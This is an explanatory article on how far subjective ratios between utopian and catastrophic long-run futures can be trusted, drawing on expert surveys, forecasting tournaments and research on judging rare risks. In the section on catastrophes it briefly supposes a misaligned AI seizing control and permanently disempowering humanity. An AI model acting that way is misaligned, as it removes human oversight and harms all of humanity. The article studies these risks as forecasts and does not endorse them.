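# How reliable are subjective ratios between catastrophic and utopian long-run outcomes?

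## What is a ratio between catastrophic and utopian outcomes?

A ratio between catastrophic and utopian outcomes compares humanity's worst possible long-run futures with its best. Some people compare probabilities, for example by saying that a very good future is twice as likely as a very bad one. Others compare amounts, for example by saying that the future will contain a thousand times as much good as bad. Either way, the number depends on judgement, because nobody has a record of past civilisations from which to count how many ended in flourishing and how many in ruin.

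People want this ratio because it helps them decide whether to focus on preventing human extinction, preventing s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), or improving the futures in which humanity survives. Preventing extinction looks attractive if survival leads mostly to good things, but less so compared with the other two aims if survival carries a serious chance of something terrible. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) makes a related distinction between Surviving and Flourishing and compares how much is at stake in each.

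### How a belief becomes a number

A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Someone who gives a utopian future a probability of 10% expects it as strongly as they would expect to draw the only red ball at random from an urn of ten balls. Two well-informed people can give different probabilities without either making an error. But if a person sorts all possible futures into classes that do not overlap, their probabilities for those classes must add up to 1.

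Elicitation is the procedure for turning a belief into a number. The simplest method is to ask the person directly. Another is to offer a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if a red ball is drawn from the urn, then vary the number of red balls until the person has no preference. This second method works poorly for the far future, because nobody can collect a prize that depends on the state of the galaxy in a million years.

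The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. With base-10 logarithms, a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 1% has about −2 and 0.1% has about −3. Going from 1% to 0.1% therefore changes the log odds by about one unit, while a change of the same 0.9 percentage points, from 50% to 50.9%, changes them by less than 0.02. The difference matters a good deal for ratios, because lowering the probability of a bad future from 1% to 0.1% makes any ratio with that probability in the denominator ten times as large.

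A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this requires many resolved questions. The long-run future will resolve only once, long after today's forecasters have died, so any evidence of their calibration has to come from other kinds of questions.

### Chances, stakes and amounts

Three quantities go by the name of "the ratio" in loose talk, and they can differ enormously.

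The outcome ratio is the probability of a utopian outcome divided by the probability of a catastrophic one. If the utopian outcome has a probability of 10% and the catastrophic one 5%, the ratio is 2. The *odds* of the utopian outcome are 1 to 9, because odds compare it with all other outcomes, including the 85% that are neither utopian nor catastrophic.

The value ratio is how bad the catastrophic outcome would be compared with how good the utopian one would be, regardless of how likely either is. Someone with a value ratio of 1 considers a 50/50 gamble between the two no better or worse than an empty universe. For someone with a ratio of 10, utopia would have to be ten times as likely as catastrophe for the gamble to break even.

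The E-ratio brings probabilities and amounts together. The term comes from Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, where it stands for how much good a person expects the future to hold per unit of bad. With one class of good outcome and one class of bad:

E = (P_good × amount of good) / (P_bad × amount of bad)

The outcome ratio and the E-ratio can support opposite conclusions. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with 1,000 units of good and a 50% chance of a future with 10 units of bad. The catastrophe is fifty times as likely as the utopia, but the expected good is 10 units and the expected bad is 5, so E is 2. Many optimistic views of the future are roughly like this. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, puts the ratio of expected happiness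 to suffering above one. But it considers the median future less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few improbable but enormously happy futures.

The formula also simplifies by treating each future as purely good or purely bad. The same paper describes a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk by the paper's definition, although the happy outnumber the unhappy ten billion to one. A full calculation of E would multiply the numbers of happy and unhappy lives in each future by that future's probability, then add the happy lives to the numerator and the unhappy lives to the denominator.

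### Setting the forecast against one's values

People weigh bads against goods differently, so even a perfect forecast of both would not settle whether the future is worth having. Althaus's second term, the N-ratio (N for "normative"), describes this weighting. A person with an N-ratio of 100:1 holds that reducing bads is a hundred times as important as increasing goods; at 1:1 the two matter equally. An E-ratio of 1000:1 means a thousand times as much expected good as bad. The summary at the top of his post states both ratios in the reverse order, but only the order in these examples fits the rule he draws from the ratios.

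The rule is that the future has positive expected value when E exceeds N. If a unit of bad counts N times as much as a unit of good, the expected value is

P_good × amount of good − N × P_bad × amount of bad

and this is above zero exactly when E is greater than N. The Center on Long-Term Risk had stated the same condition two years earlier, with "normative exchange rate" for N: efforts to prevent extinction are positive by a person's own lights only if the ratio of happiness to suffering she expects is higher than that rate.

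Take the earlier probabilities, 10% and 5%, and let the good future hold 100 units of good and the bad one 100 units of bad. The expected good is 10 units and the expected bad is 5, so E is 10/5 = 2. The balance is favourable at N = 1 (10 − 1 × 5 = 5) but unfavourable at N = 3 (10 − 3 × 5 = −5). Two people who hold these different values of N could therefore agree on every probability and every amount and still disagree about whether survival is a good bet.

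An equivalent test is whether the outcome ratio exceeds the value ratio, which is N times the amount of bad divided by the amount of good. In the worked case, the value ratio is 1 for the first person and 3 for the second, so the outcome ratio of 2 exceeds the first but not the second. It would be a mistake to weight the bad future by N when calculating E and then compare the result with N again, because that would count the person's aversion to suffering twice.

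Althaus calls the reasoning "rather simplistic", and it leaves out how tractable and how neglected each problem is. Even if the E-ratio is far above N, extinction prevention may not be the best use of effort, because raising the probability of the very best futures might do more.

N is also hard to determine. Althaus proposes to estimate it with thought experiments. One asks a person for the smallest X at which she would create a world with X people in a utopian civilisation and 100 people in extreme suffering. But the answer depends on which goods and bads the question compares. No single N-ratio describes his imaginary subject Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, yet would accept a week of depression for a single hour of flourishing.

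Experiments support his view. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans what percentage of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world at all, where happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture. The mean answer was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one. A second experiment used a scale from −100 to +100, with mild feelings at 1 point and extreme ones at 100. The mean answer was 62% when extreme happiness was set against mild suffering, and 82% when mild happiness was set against extreme suffering. Someone who weighed the points equally would have answered about 1% in the first case and 99% in the second. If the scale is taken literally, the mean answers imply an N-ratio of about 160 in the first case and about 0.05 in the second. Participants clearly took intensity into account,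 but their answers changed far too little to fit a single exchange rate. Caviola and colleagues warn that the three-to-one figure may depend on the framing, and that people may have pictured torture as more intense than falling in love.

The E-ratio also depends on whose goods and bads are counted, although it looks more like a plain forecast. Althaus imagines a hedonist with an E-ratio of 1000:1 and an AI that wants paperclips, dislikes spam emails, and has an E-ratio of 1:10. The two may agree completely that the future will contain a thousand times as much pleasure as suffering and ten times as many spam emails as paperclips. So a gap between two people's E-ratios is evidence of a factual disagreement only to the extent that they value the same things.

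### Which catastrophes belong in the denominator

The word "catastrophic" covers at least three kinds of future. The first is extinction with nothing sentient left behind, which has a value of about zero because it contains no goods and no bads. The second is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control of its future, and the value depends on what whoever holds control does with it. The third is a future worse than an empty universe, with a value below zero, because it contains great suffering and little to offset it. Of the two extremes, extinction and hell, only hell adds to the denominator of E.

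Much of the literature uses the term "existential risk", which groups different catastrophic outcomes together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that threatens either the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, points out that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a catastrophe. A misaligned AI might take control and create a future of almost no value while conserving *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas. The Center on Long-Term Risk objects to Bostrom's definition because it groups extinction with vast suffering, which many value systems would regard as far worse. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page on the discussion forum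 LessWrong, accepts that s-risks fall under the definition but similarly distinguishes existential risks that are frightening because they cause bad experiences, and not just because they prevent good ones.

The outcome ratio depends heavily on whether extinction and other worthless futures count as catastrophic. In the worked case, 10% of the probability lies on utopia, 5% on futures worse than nothing, and 85% on futures worth about zero. If a new extinction risk halves the probability of every other future, utopia falls to 5% and futures worse than nothing fall to 2.5%. The expected value of the future also halves, but E is still 2. Extinction doesn't change E because E describes what the future holds if it holds anything, which is why E bears on whether survival is worth protecting. If extinction and every other worthless future also count as catastrophic, the outcome ratio in the original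 case drops from 2 to 10/90, or 1 to 9, with no change in any belief.

Setting the value of extinction at zero assumes that nothing able to suffer comes afterwards. An AI that displaced humanity might fill space with worker machines and simulations of past worlds, and the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that some of these could have minds that suffer. Human extinction of that sort could be much worse than an empty universe, though the Center concedes that it could also be better if the minds were happy.

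There is no agreed baseline for defining an s-risk. LessWrong compares the suffering it would involve with all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares it with the suffering expected in the future, so the threshold rises when forecasts include more expected suffering.

Futures that are worse than nothing can be so bad that they dominate the expected value even if they are very unlikely. Forethought considers a theory on which goodness has an upper limit and badness has none. If a happy civilisation on the scale of one solar system already comes close to the limit, a larger one can add almost nothing. Suffering, by contrast, could keep growing with the number of star systems, and roughly 10^22 are within reach. The value ratio is then above 10^22, and any probability of the worst case greater than about one in 10^22 makes the expected value of human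 survival negative. Forethought presents this as a difficulty for the theory of value, not as a forecast. But under such a theory, no plausible outcome ratio could make the expected value positive, so the answer would depend entirely on ethics.

### A scale with seven steps

One way to reduce the confusion is to define the classes of outcomes before anyone assigns probabilities. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who write about AI risk, did this in 2022 with a seven-step scale covering the part of the universe that humanity could in principle reach.

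| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | Below Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Below Pretty Good, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
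| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of the last step |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as is physically possible |

The scale's most useful feature is its zero point, an empty universe, which marks the line between the fifth and sixth steps. Extinction that leaves nothing sentient therefore falls under Unconscious Meh, as does a universe full of mindless machinery. Only the two dystopias are worse than an empty universe. Disempowerment has no separate step and can fall under almost any step, depending on what follows.

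Even with fixed classes, a person has to choose which ones to compare. A hypothetical person might assign 5% to Strong Utopia, 15% to Weak Utopia, 10% to Pretty Good, 10% to Conscious Meh, 58% to Unconscious Meh, 1.9% to Weak Dystopia and 0.1% to Strong Dystopia. Comparing Strong Utopia with Strong Dystopia gives an outcome ratio of 50 to 1. Comparing both utopias with both dystopias gives 10 to 1. Someone who counts extinction as a catastrophe would count Unconscious Meh as catastrophic too, making the ratio 1 to 3.

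The seven probabilities don't yield an E-ratio either. Weak Dystopia ranges from slightly worse than nothing to just short of the worst physically possible, a gap Soares stresses is enormous. Two people who both give this step 2% might be imagining amounts of suffering that differ by many orders of magnitude. Respondents also decide for themselves what "value" means, so people who expect the same events can place them on different steps.

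MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) define utopia differently in *No Easy Eutopia*. They count a future as a eutopia, or near-best future, if it has at least 90% of the value of a "best feasible" future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. That 90% may be much less than 95% of all potential value, because even the best feasible future may fall far short of all potential value.

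The exact position of the bar would hardly matter if almost all futures were either close to worthless or close to ideal. Bostrom has suggested something like this. Forethought argues against it, partly because groups with different values may divide up the resources of space. If only one group uses its share in the best possible way, the total could be anywhere from almost none of the attainable value to all of it. If futures are spread out like that, lowering the bar from 95% to 90% raises the outcome ratio even though nobody's expectations have changed.

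## What ratios have people given, and how much do they disagree?

Many people have published estimates of how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, but far fewer have estimated how likely a very good future is. The main exception is a series of surveys of AI researchers, in which the median probability given to an extremely good outcome was two to ten times the median for an extremely bad one.

### Forecasts from 2026

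The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters answer questions every month. Superforecasters are people who have been highly accurate on short-run questions in forecasting tournaments. Many of the questions depend on scenarios for how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

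Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress, compared with 79 now. In the rapid scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, more than double the recent rate. Forecasts for life satisfaction changed much less, with the median in most groups and scenarios rising from the 2025 world average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 to only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040.

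Wave 9, a month earlier, covered harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100 if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15% under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by that expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. The 67% happens to equal the ratio of the two medians, 10 to 15, but the median of individual ratios can easily differ from the ratio of medians.

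The 10% assumes rapid progress, so it is not the panel's overall forecast. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier announcement of the panel's first results, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability, although one commenter argued that this misreported the answers.

The panel's answers don't give a meaningful ratio of benefits to harms, because the experts gave probabilities for the harms but mostly amounts for the benefits, such as a life expectancy of 95. The closest they came to a probability of a very good future was a 10% chance, in the rapid scenario, that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050. In the same scenario, they gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance, which would make the ratio 2. But fast growth is not utopia, especially if life satisfaction stays flat, and both events can happen. For example, a world that lost a tenth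 of its people in 2035 could be growing at 10% a year in 2050.

The panel's definition of catastrophe also fits long-run outcomes poorly. It includes the loss of a tenth of humanity, but humanity might recover completely from that, and then the long-run outcome would not be catastrophic in any sense relevant here. The definition excludes permanent disempowerment if nobody dies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from Wave 8 of its survey, in April and May 2026. In that wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. These figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, so someone who is barely optimistic counts as much as someone who is certain.

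The same wave used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their impact on society. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would reach the top level, which also includes the rise of humans. But the scale measures the size of an impact, not whether it is good, so the top level could include both utopia and extinction.

### What a probability of doom implies

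A person's probability of catastrophe sets only an upper limit on their outcome ratio. If they give catastrophe a probability of p, and no future is both catastrophic and utopian, then utopia can have a probability of at most 1 − p, so the ratio is at most (1 − p)/p. If p is 25%, the limit is 3, and the person's ratio reaches it only if they believe that every future without a catastrophe is a utopia.

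The 25% figure was the median answer in a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, the middle half of answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The ceilings on the outcome ratio therefore range from 19 to 1 down to 1 to 19.

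People who attend such a meeting have mostly decided already that these risks deserve attention, so their high figures are unsurprising. They also disagreed about what they were forecasting. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. The ceiling doesn't apply to that view, because the same future could count as both disempowerment and utopia.

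An audience at a public event at Harvard was even more pessimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Likely reasons for the difference include self-selection, different wording, answer ranges instead of free responses, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

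Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave much lower figures. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 their mean probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI. The paper contrasts this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, including about 10 percentage points from AI. It presents both as probabilities of extinction, but Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which is broader.

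Individual estimates differ even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for prominent people in the AI debate, including these:

| Person | Probability of "doom" | Ceiling on the outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 1 to 999 |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | about 1.2 to 1 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Vitalik Buterin | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | above 9,999 to 1 |

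Yampolskiy's probability is at least about 10,000 times LeCun's. Yampolskiy's odds are 999 to 1 and LeCun's are at most 1 to 9,999, so their odds differ by a factor of at least about ten million. Some people on the list use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe, so part of the gap may come from different definitions. The ceiling is also almost uninformative for someone like LeCun, because a person can consider catastrophe nearly impossible and still expect a mediocre future.

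### Both ends in one question

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". The survey gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of the best category and human extinction as an example of the worst.

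*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey that began in late 2019 and asked a similar question. The outcome ratios below are the median for "extremely good" divided by the median for "extremely bad".

| Year and source | Respondents | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,704 | 10% | 5% | 2 |
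| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 559 | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 373 | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| 2016, earlier survey in the same series | 352 in the whole survey | 20% | 5% | 4 |

AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which the table does not include.

The ratio rose from 4 to 10 between 2016 and 2019, then fell to 2 by 2022. The rise came entirely from a drop of three percentage points in the median for extremely bad outcomes. The surveyed researchers' overall outlook hardly changed over that period. On a scale where "on balance good" counts as 1 and neutral as 0, Zhang and colleagues calculated an average of 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2019 survey also used a less demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence for most respondents, namely machines that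 outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

The fall in the ratio from 10 to 2 reflects a larger change in the answers. The median for extremely good outcomes halved, from 20% to 10%, while the median for extremely bad outcomes rose from 2% to 5%, which only returned it to its 2016 level. Anyone who had used the 2019 ratio to set priorities would have had to cut it by 80% three years later.

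A ratio of medians also need not match any one researcher's ratio, because each median is the middle answer for its own outcome, and different people may have given each one. The five medians in the 2019 survey (20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%) add up to only 75%, although the five outcomes are meant to cover every possibility. The median of the researchers' individual ratios could be well above or below 10.

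Means and medians also differ. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, while the median was 5% both times, because a minority gave very high answers. The gap was wider for a separate question in 2023 about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", where the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Using means instead of medians therefore puts a much larger number in the denominator.

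In 2023, 36% of respondents gave no usable ratio because they assigned zero probability to at least one extreme, which makes the ratio zero, infinite or undefined. Some of these zeros may be small probabilities rounded down, but the ratio depends heavily on their exact size. If utopia has a probability of 10%, a catastrophe probability of 0.1% gives a ratio of 100, and one of 0.001% gives 10,000.

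Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the pessimists, who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A high probability of doom is therefore poor evidence that a person thinks utopia is unlikely.

The labels limit what the ratio can mean. The good example, "rapid growth in human flourishing", is a much lower bar than MacAskill and Moorhouse's eutopia, and the bad example is extinction rather than a future worse than extinction. A respondent who took both examples literally would be comparing a good future with an empty one, so their answer would not measure the chance of anything worse.

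It is hard to know how literally respondents took the question about extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues note that the answers were close to those for the questions about extinction or severe disempowerment, which had medians of 5% or 10%. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined may have involved extinction or disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, is more cautious in *FAQ* (2025), a later account of the methods. She acknowledges that it is unclear which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind, and sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of them. Some respondents wrote about other risks in their own words.

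The sample seems reasonably good. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the full sample, so the figure does not depend on a group of people preoccupied with the risk.

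The effect of having thought more about the subject is less clear, because two of the paper's tables seem to conflict. In one, people who had thought more gave a median of 15% to extremely good outcomes and 5% to extremely bad ones, so the ratio of medians is 3. In the other, only 41% of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10% to extremely good outcomes, while 71% gave more than 10% to extremely bad ones. That puts the median at 10% or lower for good outcomes and above 10% for bad ones, so the ratio would be below 1. The tables cannot both be right if they divide respondents in the same way.

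In an older survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, experts put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). This figure allows only a rougher comparison because it combines the two categories, so it cannot serve as the denominator of a ratio between extremes.

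### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike the surveys of AI researchers, which collected quick answers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave participants months to think and argue, from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants forecast long-run risks and dozens of shorter-run events, exchanged written arguments in teams, and could earn bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

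The organisers asked about catastrophe and extinction, so the tournament gives only denominators. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues cite these medians, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Median by 2100 | Confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
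| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |

The intervals show how uncertain each group's median is, given the number of people in it, but not how uncertain the individual forecasters were or how much their answers differed.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds during months of discussion, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so some of the disagreement may be about how dangerous the world is in general rather than about AI. Those who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates for every risk, but skill at predicting views is not evidence that their own forecasts were right.

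Who joined and who dropped out may also have widened the gap. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that community. The experts' medians may therefore not represent their fields.

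The individual forecasts behind these medians vary widely. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 forecasts of the probability of extinction from AI. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo calls these answers unreasonable because nobody can be infinitely confident that extinction won't happen, but supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically low number.

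Grilo expressed the other forecasts as annual risks. When these are converted back into probabilities for the whole period to 2100, the 5th percentile is about one in a million and the 95th is about 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high. The lowest answer above zero is about one in 100 billion, and the highest is about 92%.

### Disagreement between groups and within them

In the tournament, the medians of AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of about 8, and those of general existential-risk experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of about 12.5. These gaps are roughly one order of magnitude, while the middle 90% of individual forecasts spans more than five orders of magnitude, so most of the spread must be within the groups.

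Comparing medians with the tails of a distribution exaggerates the contrast somewhat. But even without two outliers, the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The middle half of such a spread would cover a factor of about 30, several times the gap between the AI experts' median and the superforecasters'. The general existential-risk experts agreed more closely, within one or two orders of magnitude, though there were only 15 of them.

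The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future, where the probabilities were smallest. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. Their median was about 37 times the superforecasters' for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the differences between groups were much smaller. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both industry and academia, and 5% whether respondents had studied in Asia, North America or elsewhere. The medians for extremely good outcomes ranged from 10% to 15%, so the ratios of good to bad medians were between 2 and 3. Individual answers varied widely, so knowing where a researcher works or studied would hardly help predict her ratio. Of all respondents, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes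 at least a 10% chance, and 42% gave them less than 5%.

Groups assembled in different ways can still give very different estimates. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment at the summit was 25%, about 66 times the superforecasters' median for AI extinction. But the summit survey asked a broader question and came more than three years later, so the gap reflects differences in question and date as well as belief.

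Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe is enough by itself to make the outcome ratio very large or less than one. Suppose everyone in the tournament had given utopia a 10% chance. The superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction would then imply a ratio of about 26 to 1, and the AI experts' median a ratio of about 3 to 1. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the individual forecasts would imply ratios of about 100,000 to 1 and 1 to 4.

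## How well do people judge rare events and the ratios between them?

Much of the disagreement about outcome ratios comes from small probabilities of catastrophe, and people judge rare events poorly. Psychologists have established that people who don't know how often a rare event happens tend to guess too high. They have also established that people who know an event has a 1% chance often act as if the chance were larger, a habit called probability weighting. Popular accounts often merge these findings, although the first is about beliefs and the second is about choices.

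Overestimating a small probability can distort an outcome ratio directly, because the ratio compares two estimated probabilities. Probability weighting only becomes a problem later, when someone uses the ratio to decide what to do, because a person can estimate a small probability correctly and still give it too much weight in the decision.

### Estimating how many people die

The classic evidence on beliefs comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people in Oregon about 41 causes of death. The true figures, taken from US statistics, ranged from no deaths a year for smallpox to about 738,000 for heart disease and 1.7 million for all diseases together.

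In one experiment, students estimated how many people died from each cause per year. One group first learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other learned that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows the geometric mean of each group's answers, an average that a few huge answers cannot dominate.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, group told 50,000 | Estimate, group told 1,000 |
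|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated the rare causes of death and underestimated the common ones. The first group's estimates changed from too high to too low at about 800 deaths a year, and the second group's at about 250. The group that heard the larger number gave higher estimates for most causes, an example of anchoring.

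The students knew roughly which causes of death were more common. On a logarithmic scale, their mean estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true figures. But the true figures differed by a factor of more than 800,000, and over that range a person can get a high correlation just by knowing that cancer kills more people than lightning does.

People had the most trouble telling apart the rarest causes of death. On the curves that Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted to the answers, an increase from 10 deaths to 100 only about doubles the estimate, while an increase from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies it by nearly five. The mean estimates for smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, were 88 and 37 deaths a year. If people's judgments about the long-run future are equally insensitive at low probabilities, they will struggle to distinguish a 0.1% chance of catastrophe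 from a 1% chance.

### Saying how many times as likely

Another experiment asked for ratios directly, which makes it the closest parallel to an outcome ratio. The participants were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed citizens in the community. For each of 106 pairs of causes of death, participants chose the likelier cause and wrote down how many times as likely it was. The instructions included a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000, so participants knew that very large answers were acceptable.

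The next table compares true ratios with the geometric means of the answers. A number below 1 means the group, on average, got the order wrong.

| Likelier cause | Less likely cause | True ratio | Students | League members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accidents | Diabetes | 1.42 | 356 | 100 |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Asthma | Botulism | 920 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
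| All cancer | Excess cold | 982 | 1,490 | 4,337 |
| Stroke | Botulism | 102,000 | 106 | 468 |

Students chose the more likely cause 71% of the time and League members 77%. Both groups did reasonably well when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but often chose wrongly when the ratio was smaller.

Participants' numerical estimates were much less accurate than their choices. The median student was wrong by a factor of 22.5 on average, and the median League member by a factor of 17.6. Even the best participant in either group was wrong by a factor of about 5.

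Beneath the scatter there was a clear trend, in which large ratios came out too small. The lines of best fit were roughly:

students: judged ratio = 1.40 × (true ratio)^0.57

League members: judged ratio = 2.03 × (true ratio)^0.70

On these lines, a true ratio of 100 becomes about 19 for the students and 51 for the League members. A true ratio of 100,000 becomes about 990 and 6,400.

The wrong answers were still consistent with each other. On average, students judged accidents 26.3 times as likely as stroke and stroke 10.5 times as likely as emphysema, which together imply that accidents are 276 times as likely as emphysema. When asked about that pair directly, they answered 269, but the true figure is about 5. Checking that probabilities for utopia, catastrophe and everything in between are consistent therefore tells someone little about whether they are accurate.

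People can also produce a ratio by estimating each event separately and dividing. Separate estimates for stroke and botulism give ratios of 28 and 54, even further from the true ratio of 102,000 than the students' direct answer of 106. Across all the pairs, asking for the ratio directly was more accurate when the true ratio was at least 10, and dividing separate estimates was more accurate below that.

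People do not always compress ratios. Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the ratio task with the frequencies of English words and the numbers of people in various occupations. The exponent was 0.84 for occupations and 1.03 for words, so people did not compress the ratios between words, although they overestimated them by a factor of about two. It is therefore unlikely that people compressed the ratios between causes of death simply because they were reluctant to write large numbers. Exposure may be a better explanation, since people read thousands of words every day but encounter few deaths. The first pair in each task may also have contributed, because people judged the ratio to be low for the first pair of causes and high for the first pairs of words and occupations.

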